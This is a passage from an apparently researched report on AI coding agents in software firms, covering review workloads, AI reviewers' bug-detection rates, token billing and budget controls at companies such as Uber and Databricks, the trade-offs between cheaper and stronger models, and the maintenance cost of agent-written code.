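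In the same survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and benefits if managers believe that review is overloaded. But the 718 firms' records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, are consistent with the survey's findings.

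Developers also do a lot of checking before a pull request exists. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a Stanford collection of agent sessions that has tripled to almost 18,000 since its first release, now reports that 59% of the code agents write ends up in commits, up from 44%. Developers decide not to commit about 30% of it, and the agent itself rewrites most of the other uncommitted code.

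Users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it on about half of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users had to notice most misunderstandings themselves. A larger share of the code survived (65%) in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything the developer committed. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less careful checking. The developers in the collection chose to have their sessions logged, so they are probably keener on agents than most developers.

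### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of review under this pressure. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and did not limit its developers' use of AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

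Output barely changed when the announcement came. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company passed its target in the tenth month.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing developers who started using AI with coworkers whose use didn't change at the time. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use. At April 2026 usage levels, output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

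The rest of the doubling reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, AI review tools or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This pattern is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the jump at adoption, because productive developers also generate more AI code.

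The records show no sign that the public target tempted people to split their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Some of the added lines may be long-winded AI code, and nobody measured what the extra pull requests were worth to customers.

Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which date back as far as 2012. The 12% gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. The company-wide average is still a poor guide for a firm whose main product is legacy code.

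### Twice the load per reviewer

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Pull requests | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by the company as AI-authored | Almost none | 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
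| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50% | 50% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those months, the number that drew a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more pull requests but couldn't keep up with the increase. The typical reviewer also approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show that.

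AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. Among changes that drew a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, at least 114 hours at the peak in 2025, and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it sent fewer changes through human review.

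Few firms merge so many changes without a human reviewer, according to Jellyfish's figures. In public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for changes that people wrote.

That comparison depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40% of the agent-authored pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. A firm that tracks how much of its code people review needs to decide first how to count these developers.

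### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. ("Lights-off" means that AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.) Each change contained a known bug. Human reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs before the merge, and people reported the other half afterwards. The AI reviewers saw each change as it stood at the time, with no hint that it contained a bug, and ranked their findings by severity.

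Claude Opus 5 included the known bug among its top five findings in 79.6% of cases where people had caught the bug and 64.2% of cases where they had missed it, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. The 64.2% is the most useful figure for a firm that already has human reviewers, because it estimates the share of bugs they miss that an AI reviewer would catch. A firm that replaced its reviewers with Opus 5 would miss about a fifth of the bugs they catch.

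Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the test. This follows from the test's design, in which people catch all of one half by definition and the agent catches 64.2% of the other half. None of these figures include bugs that nobody has found yet.

Detection fell by up to 25.5% on private code, in a test of 800 changes from two very large company repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project, or of how the program behaves when it runs. The difference in how many bugs were visible explains about a fifth of the drop in detection. Another possible reason is that the models saw some of the public projects' bug fixes in training.

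Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8% of their turns. In one case every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both said that it worked. A coding agent that misunderstands its task can write the same kind of confident but wrong description.

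A firm that wants AI to replace the reviewer also needs it to decide whether to accept each change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well AI models do this on 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed the project's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The best combination, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all nine combinations, the models accepted the wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected the correct ones in 27 of 315.

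The stricter standard may have been too strict, because in 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checks for behaviour that the original bug report may not require. Two of the three researchers work on a tool that uses AI to review every change, so the poor scores are against their commercial interest.

Even so, a reviewer this weak is useful. By the same standard, about 167 of every 1,000 agent-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, and Opus at high effort would let through about 75 of them. If it also turned away 9% of the good changes, the share of merged changes that are wrong would fall from 17% to about 9%. Opus's reviews cost about nine cents each on average. A firm could reasonably add such a check, but couldn't rely on it alone for code that handles payments.

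### One model checking its own kind of mistake

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) sets out the main objection. Suppose the agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it would each miss 30% of a certain kind of fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of those faults get past both. If they share blind spots, as two copies of one model may, 30% get through, the same as with no review. A reviewer with no separate specification can also compare the code only with itself, so it can't tell that an internally consistent tax-number check is wrong for Portugal.

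The evidence on how well models judge their own work is mixed. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical proof tool had shown to be insecure. When asked to look for security problems, the models recognised 70 of the 89 pieces (79%) as insecure. So a model can spot mistakes it made while writing. But because every example was insecure, a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%.

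Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked agents whether a finished piece of work was correct. The agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The main part of that study measured how much harm undetected mistakes do later. Ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one, and nobody told them whether their work was right. They completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. Much of the gap comes from compounding. At a 95% success rate per request, about 36% of chains would have no errors, and about 39% had none. The other completed chains had errors that the agent later repaired.

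Most errors stayed in the code, however, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from correct code. When the earlier work was correct, agents built on their own code nearly as well as on human-written code. The agents' own tests did little to get errors fixed, because an agent that misunderstands a request tends to write tests based on the same misunderstanding. One outside message saying that the work was wrong, followed by one repair attempt, raised the completion rate from 51% to 59%.

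The message helped because it came from tests that the agent hadn't written. A list of valid numbers from the Portuguese tax authority would help with the tax-number form in the same way. It would catch the Lisbon fault no matter which models wrote and reviewed the code.

### What machine review costs

AI review is cheap compared with a human reviewer's time. In Yang and colleagues' test, Opus 5's reviews cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. The same money would pay for less than two minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. At the mandate company's rate of 44 pull requests per developer per month, reviewing every one this way would cost about $130 per developer a month.

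Reading an AI review's findings costs more than running the review. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Opus 5 produced about six findings per change. If an engineer spends two minutes on each, the 12 minutes cost $20, nearly seven times the price of the review. A false alarm takes as long to check as a real bug, so a tool that reports fewer doubtful findings can be cheaper overall even if it costs more to run.

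The size of the change and the state of the code also affect the token bill. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had a team of five agents review and repair 465 agent-written pull requests, using three models. Size had the largest effect. Based on their estimates, doubling the number of changed lines raises the token bill by 25% to 51%.

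One large review is therefore cheaper than two half-sized ones. But Yang and colleagues found that agents miss more bugs in larger changes, and since a review costs a few dollars, the saving is rarely worth a missed bug.

CodeHealth scores how easy code is to maintain, from 1 to 10. Each additional point was associated with agents using 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. A change to typical healthy code (score 9.7) would cost 22% to 35% less to review and repair than a change of the same size to typical unhealthy code (score 2.8). The link disappears after allowing for file length, so the saving probably comes from agents having less to read. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the score. The saving on a $3 review is about a dollar at most, which wouldn't pay for cleaning up old code unless the clean-up also saved developers' time.

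### Keeping people for the risky changes

If people can't read every change, a firm has to choose which ones they read. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread. Changes to payment logic, access rights, database structure or interfaces shared by several teams would go to an engineer who owns that area. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves. Gill sells the tool that does the remaining checking, but the rules would work with any tool.

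Under these rules the tax-number change would need a human reviewer, because it adds a column to the database. The engineer who owns the customer records would have a good chance of knowing about the marketing export. A later correction to the number format could go out with only a machine review. The fault in Lisbon might still get through, but it would annoy only one customer and be quick to repair.

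Yang and colleagues would also use stronger models and careful human reading for large changes that mix several kinds of work. They support merging without human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little damage. Their results also suggest what reviewers should look for, since people were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems.

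Many organisations aren't ready for this. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for AI-generated code. While 30% tracked their token use, only 22% tracked the defects that reached users, so most couldn't copy CodeRabbit's rule about engineers' records.

A rule also has to be able to stop a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, which blocks the change. If an agent can merge payment code while the owner's review is still pending, the firm has only an advisory review.

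### Why reverts stayed flat

Although many changes at the mandate company skipped human review, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change already merged, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

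One explanation is that human review had been partly redundant. The studies Monperrus cites found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and AI tools can do that too. By April 2026 the company's AI tools were checking 84% of changes, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such tools find many of the bugs people miss. If this explanation is right, the company lost little when it stopped having people read every change.

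The other explanation is that the harm takes time to appear. Teams usually revert a change only when a fault appears quickly and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Teams fix most bugs instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Safer changes may also be more likely to get the AI label. Much of the growth came in the study's last few months, which left little time for problems to surface. The harm from lost understanding appears only when someone has to alter code that nobody on the team has read.

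The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality at this company, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Both could be true if the small changes do little harm and the large ones do damage more slowly.

A firm could test this on its own code by having engineers read 100 merged changes, picked at random from those that no person reviewed, as carefully as they would read payment code. If they found no serious fault, the share of unreviewed changes with a serious fault that a careful reader can find would probably be below 3%. At an hour per change, the test would cost about $10,000, and the firm wouldn't have to wait for customers to find the faults.

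## What the AI costs compared with the engineers

AI can use up a firm's budget even when each task costs little compared with a developer's time. An AI review of one change costs about $3, and the break-even rule allowed $20 for an agent to write a change that would take $800 of a developer's time. Yet Uber, the ride-hailing company, had used up its AI budget for 2026 by about April. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same month that computing for his team cost far more than its people. His team does deep-learning research, so its bill probably includes training models as well as running agents. Uber's bill is closer to what an ordinary software firm would face.

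### How an agent's bill builds up

Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks Uber's spending into six terms that multiply together:

users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one instruction and the agent's response. A request is one call to the AI model, and an agent may make dozens in a turn as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time, including every file and test result it has collected.

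Suppose the agent adding the tax-number field starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 100 requests, each 2,000 tokens longer than the last. The final request contains 218,000 tokens, and the model reads 11.9 million in total. At $4 per million, that costs about $48. Half as many requests would cost about $14, so doubling the length of the job more than triples the bill. These figures exclude the agent's output, which vendors bill at a higher rate.

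Vendors reduce this cost by storing, or caching, the unchanged part of the conversation and charging a tenth of the normal price to reread it. If every reread comes from the cache, the $48 falls to about $6. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. If the engineer takes a ten-minute break near the end of the job, the five-minute cache expires, and storing all 218,000 tokens again adds about a dollar. The one-hour cache would have added 65 cents to the whole job. Uber's engineers often leave sessions idle for more than five minutes, so Uber switched them to the one-hour cache.

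The text a session starts with also adds to the cost, because the agent resends it with every request. At Uber, descriptions of more than 100 tools added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to a session before the engineer had typed anything. Agents there now look up a tool's description only when they need it.

An agent makes more requests when its searches fail and it has to retry. Uber gave an agent the same data question twice, using the same model. With a map of the company's systems and data, the agent answered correctly in 38 seconds. Without the map, it searched for 20 minutes, started two more agents, hit three errors and gave a wrong answer. Uber chose this example to promote the map, but it shows how a failed attempt can cost more than a successful one.

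Running agents in parallel multiplies the bill, since each one has its own conversation. The firm's cloud provider may also charge for running tests. If an agent runs a half-hour test suite ten times on machines that cost $2 an hour, the firm pays $10, more than the $6 for cached tokens. The $20 allowed for the tax-number change would cover that attempt but not a second one. Stevens Institute of Technology estimates that an unconstrained agent costs $5 to $8 per software issue.

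### From seat licences to metered use

Vendors of coding tools used to charge mostly by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each user. Under a seat licence, extra tasks cost the firm nothing, so its main decision is how many seats to buy. With metering, each task adds to the bill, and an engineer can now spend the firm's money by leaving an agent running overnight.

Vendors still sell individual plans that can cost far less than metered use, but larger companies can no longer buy them. Willison pays $100 a month to each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and uses about $1,000 of tokens a month from each at metered prices. If 200 engineers each used one vendor as heavily as he does, their employer would pay $20,000 a month at the individual rate and about $200,000 at metered prices.

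Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April 2026 that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. Uber had set that budget before agents became popular, and it encouraged heavy use by ranking engineers on internal leaderboards. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the budget had lasted four months. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) later described the money as Uber's IT budget, which would be far larger. None of these reports gives the budget in dollars, so the overrun is better evidence that Uber forecast poorly than that it couldn't afford the bill.

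Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Some later accounts understate the limit by omitting that it applies to each tool. An engineer with two tools could spend $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, which Willison calculates is about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Average spending was probably lower, since $36,000 is the most an engineer could spend on two tools without an exception.

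By late August Uber had replaced separate budgets for each tool with one allowance for all the tools engineers use directly. Engineers see a running total of their spending, get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the expected amount, and need a manager's approval to spend more. Medisetty reports that weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. Because these periods differ, the cost per request did not necessarily fall 9.4-fold. For one model that Uber tracked throughout, the cost of 1,000 requests fell 34% from its peak.

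### Controlling the bill without rationing it

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, also began with a single monthly spending limit for each engineer. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers hit it every month and had to request an increase, according to Agrawal, Cao and colleagues in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*. Each increase was permanent, so an engineer who needed extra money for one project kept the higher limit afterwards.

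A limit low enough to stop a faulty program that starts a hundred agents within hours of the fault would also interrupt ordinary work. Databricks therefore replaced its single limit with a daily limit and a monthly one. An engineer who reaches the daily limit gets a message and can raise the limit at once by clicking a button to confirm that the spending is intentional, but a program running unattended can't click the button. The monthly limit is high enough that a typical engineer never reaches it, and a manager can raise it only for the length of a project.

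Agrawal and colleagues use illustrative dollar amounts, so readers can't tell what Databricks spends per engineer. They also credit much of the result to a product that Databricks sells, though the same approach would work with any tool that meters all of a firm's agents in one place.

Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues report in *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* that Databricks cut its token use and the resulting cost by almost 50% by changing the cache settings and the software around the models. The company observed no loss of quality. They warn that AI spending would eventually have overtaken revenue if it had kept growing at its earlier pace. Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and the finance company Ramp gave them similar accounts of their own controls, and every company they spoke to treated a hard cut-off as a last resort.

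### What firms spend per employee

Ramp provides company cards and bill payments, so it can see what its customers pay AI vendors. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes data from more than 70,000 American businesses. Ramp divides each firm's AI spending by all its employees, including those who never write code, then ranks the firms into groups and reports the median for each group.

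In October 2026, the top 1% of firms spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI, the top 10% spent $801, and the median firm spent $16.32, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The median firm's spending would barely cover one cheap subscription per person.

The top figure is volatile. It stood at $7,205 in August, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warns that the group is small and that late transactions can change the estimate. The figure also covers more than coding. TechInformed lists its components as subscriptions, coding agents, cloud computing on AI chips, and tokens that firms buy for their own programs. If a start-up sells a chatbot, the cost of its customers' conversations would therefore count as AI spending per employee.

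The relevant comparison for these bills is an engineer's fully loaded pay, meaning salary plus benefits and the other costs of employing someone. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) puts this at $224,000 a year for a senior American engineer, or about $18,700 a month. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compares this with Ramp's June figure of $89,000 a year for the top 1% of firms and concludes that they spend 40% of an engineer's cost on AI. But Tunguz treats Ramp's figure as spending per engineer, when it is spending per employee.

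AI spending per engineer could be much higher than spending per employee. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Suppose a firm in the top 1% matches that share and engineers make up 40% of its staff. Its $10,200 per employee then becomes $18,360 per engineer, about what the engineer costs. The 40% is an assumption, and some of the money probably goes to running the firm's products. Still, a few firms may already spend as much on AI for engineers as on the engineers themselves.

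Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. Its announcement gives no dollar figure or method, and does not specify which country's salaries it means. Gartner assumes that light users will become regular ones, vendors will keep moving to metered prices, and model prices will rise as vendors try to recover their investment.

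On the same assumptions as before, firms in Ramp's top 10% spend about $1,440 a month per engineer. This spending would have to rise almost ninefold to match a salary of $150,000 a year. If the price of a token halved in the meantime, engineers would have to use about 17 times as many tokens. Gartner's forecast is possible for firms that run many agents for each engineer, but the typical firm would have to change much faster.

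Ramp's records show little sign so far of agents working without engineers. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Agents that worked around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on a Sunday. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The pattern doesn't rule out unattended agents, because an agent that reviews every pull request uses few tokens when nobody submits one. But it fits Chen and Stratton's finding that adopters had not significantly cut their staff. This means most firms pay for AI on top of their engineers' salaries.

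### How much extra output pays for the bill

Assume that an engineer's finished work is worth what the engineer costs. The AI then breaks even when

extra finished output = monthly AI bill ÷ monthly cost of the engineer

The formula also works for a firm that wants the same output from fewer people. If each of 100 engineers costs $18,667 a month and uses $3,000 of AI, the firm needs a 16% gain in output per engineer to break even. With that gain, 86 engineers with AI can do the work of 100 without it for about the same total cost.

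| Monthly AI bill per engineer | Where the figure comes from | Extra finished output needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Willison's individual plan with one vendor | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | The same use at metered prices | 5% |
| $1,500 | Uber's June limit for one tool | 8% |
| $3,000 | Uber's June limit for two tools | 16% |
| $10,200 | Ramp's top 1%, if everyone is an engineer | 55% |
| $18,360 | Ramp's top 1%, if 40% of staff are engineers | 98% |

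Chen and Stratton's records ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished issues and epics, and a 12% gain would justify spending at most $2,240 per engineer per month on AI. The 20% gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured would justify about $3,730. Newer agents may justify more spending, but a firm that spends $10,200 per engineer per month would need a far larger gain than researchers have measured in finished work across whole companies.

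The gain also has to be worth something to customers. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not yet connect the company's AI use to, for example, 25% more useful features (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). At Uber's pay levels, it would take a gain of about 11% to cover a $3,000 bill.

The same spending on tokens is harder to justify where engineers earn less. If an engineer costs $5,000 a month, a $1,500 monthly token bill breaks even only if the engineer's output rises by 30%. Firms with lower salaries therefore have more reason to limit agents to the tasks they do best.

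An average bill can hide large differences between people. The consultancy Accenture found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for most of the cost in nearly every deployment it examined (Cohen, 2026, *Our AI agent experience*). At the company that set out to double its output, the heaviest users roughly tripled theirs. If AI caused all of that gain and the extra work was worth as much as the rest, the gain would justify a bill of about $37,000 a month for each of them. Another heavy user may have spent the same money on a loop that produced nothing.

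Cohen therefore argues against caps and for comparing the cost of each finished piece of work with and without AI. In one example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, and three staff with no experience building websites then made one in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens. The comparison leaves out their nine days of combined work, which would add only about $8,000 even at an engineer's full cost. The saving is easier to count than in METR's example of a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand, because the firm would have bought a website anyway.

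### When a cheaper model costs more

A firm can also cut its bill by choosing a cheaper model. Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Suppose Opus costs $20 a task, Ergo costs $2, and a person must redo each failure at a cost of $800. Using Ergo saves $18 a task on tokens, but it fails on 20 more tasks in every 100 than Opus does, which adds an average of $160 a task in rework. Ergo is cheaper overall only if redoing a failure costs less than $90, which is just under an hour of work at $100 an hour.

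If automatic tests catch the failures, the firm can try Ergo on every task and send only the failures to Opus. Ergo costs $2 a task, and sending 35% of tasks to Opus adds an average of $7, for a total of $9 a task instead of $20 with Opus alone. The table assumes that Opus can do every task that Ergo can.

| Approach | AI cost per task | Rework per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $20 | $120 | $140 |
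| Ergo alone | $2 | $280 | $282 |
| Ergo first, failures to Opus 5.5 | $9 | $120 | $129 |

This works only with good tests. If the tests miss 10% of the failures and people have to redo those tasks later, the combination costs about $144 a task, more than Opus alone. The break-even miss rate is about 7%, or lower if faults cost more once they reach users. Ordinary tests can easily miss more than that, as they did with the agent-written changes to Django. The cheap model is best suited to tasks with precise, independent tests, such as converting data from one format to another.

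Firms already divide work between cheaper and stronger models in several ways. Wendell and colleagues describe tools in which a cheap model does the work and calls a stronger one for help, and others in which the stronger model delegates the simpler parts. Databricks' own router, which picks a model for each request, cut the average cost of a task by more than 30% while roughly matching the quality of the most expensive model available to it. Uber gives well-defined subtasks to cheaper models by default.

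The newest model isn't always worth its price. Stripe found that Opus 4.7 cost more than Opus 4.6 without being meaningfully better, and didn't offer it to its engineers. An engineering leader quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *token spend breaks budgets* complained that many developers choose the most expensive model by default for a gain of a few per cent and exhaust their budgets almost immediately. Stripe and Uber test models on their own work before choosing one. A smaller firm could do the same with a few dozen past changes whose correct results it already knows.

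### Where prices are heading

The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and Kharazian reports a further 21% drop in a single month by early November. Part of the fall comes from firms moving to cheaper models, so the price of any one model may have fallen less. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced price cuts over the summer, and Kharazian expects competition from SpaceXAI to push prices down further.

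Cheaper tokens don't guarantee a smaller bill. Rogelberg cites research by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. Paying half the price for 5.5 times as many tokens would make the bill 2.75 times as large. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. In Ramp's latest data, spending by engineering teams has fallen since the summer even as their use has risen, so the effect may be weakening for software.

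Others expect prices to rise because they think AI companies are selling below cost to win customers. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, suggests that tokens may never be cheaper than they are now. Willison's $100 plans are some evidence of subsidy, since their tokens are a tenth of the metered price. But vendors don't publish what it costs them to produce a token, so the plans may still be priced above cost.

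Anthropic probably sells most of its tokens for more than they cost to produce. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion for that quarter. If customers had bought the same amount, prices about 3% higher would have covered the loss, and the company's costs include developing new models as well as running existing ones. In June, Tunguz put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $5 billion and its spending on computing at about $10 billion, which would imply very large losses, but that revenue figure was far too low. Other vendors may be losing more than Anthropic.

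A vendor that raised its prices sharply would also risk losing customers to open models like Ergo, which any cloud company can run and sell. Few firms have switched so far. In August, only 6.4% of Ramp's AI-buying customers used services that offer such models. The possibility of switching still limits what vendors can charge, especially for routine coding, because open models are weaker at the hardest tasks.

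A firm can allow for either outcome by checking how much the AI's price would have to change to reverse its decision. With the AI at $20, delegating the tax-number change gains $390, so it would remain worthwhile until the AI cost about 20 times as much. Delegating the $250 task gains only $5, which a 25% rise in the AI's price would wipe out.

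## Defects, security and upkeep after the code is merged

The $390 gain from delegating the tax-number change assumed that the agent's code would cost no more to maintain than a developer's. Maintenance and later changes usually make up most of a program's total cost over its life (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*).

Suppose the field costs $800 to write and then needs two small changes a year, at $300 each, for ten years. Upkeep comes to $6,000. If the agent's version costs only 6.5% more to change, the extra upkeep cancels the $390 saving.

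Technical debt, such as a number check copied into three places, adds to this cost gradually. Suppose AI makes a team 25% faster, but the debt it leaves makes every change take 2% longer each month. The team is back to its old pace after about a year. After about two years, it has produced less in total than it would have without AI, though a three-month study would have shown a gain.

### Speed and complexity in projects that adopted AI

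*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Each adoption is dated by the first Cursor settings file in the repository. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading coding model, and the estimates cover the six months after adoption. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months.

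*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to 518 projects in which agents had opened at least ten pull requests. Most of the projects began using agents in the spring or summer of 2025. The data end in November 2025, so almost all of them predate Claude Opus 4.5. In 117 of the projects, developers were already using an AI editor when they began using agents.

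| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3%, not significant | 36% | 3%, not significant |
| Lines added | 29% | 77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings | 30% | 18% | 19%, not significant |
| Complexity | 42% | 35% | 43% |

The warnings come from static analysis, in which a program scans code without running it and flags risky patterns. Complexity is a score for how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow.

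Agents made projects faster only where they were the first AI tool. Projects that had already used AI tools were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected by the sixth month. That estimate is uncertain because the researchers found only 73 comparison projects for this group, and the complexity of the group's code had started to rise two months before the first agent pull request.

Complexity and warnings are totals for the whole project, so they rise as it grows. In a second model that controlled for the size of the code base, Cursor's effect on complexity was only 9%, and its effect on warnings disappeared. Most of the extra burden therefore came from having more code to maintain, so whether it was worthwhile depends on whether the code was needed.

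The second model also estimates how much debt slows later work. He and colleagues write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, but their published coefficient implies a cut of about 39%. With that coefficient, the measured 42% rise in complexity would cut the next month's lines by about 22%. That slowdown matters, but it is too small to explain why the early gain vanished. They estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's effect on speed.

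They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects did keep a gain in months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains in commits five to seven months after adoption, but they followed individual developers, who can take a tool from one project to the next.

### Following agents' code after the merge

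Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, a period spanning several generations of models. They recorded whether later commits changed or removed each line, and why. Agents' lines were about as likely to change as people's, but they needed more bug fixes. Six months after the merge, bug-fixing commits had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After adjusting for project and file type, the rate of bug fixes was 49% higher for agents' code, with a plausible range of 5% to 112%.

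The absolute difference is about 130 extra lines in every 10,000. The amount of code merged matters more. If agents let a firm merge three times as many lines, bug fixes would touch about 4.4 times as many lines as before, and the extra volume alone would triple the number.

The upkeep that agents' code needed, relative to people's code, was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This association was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. People did more than half of the bug fixing on code that agents wrote.

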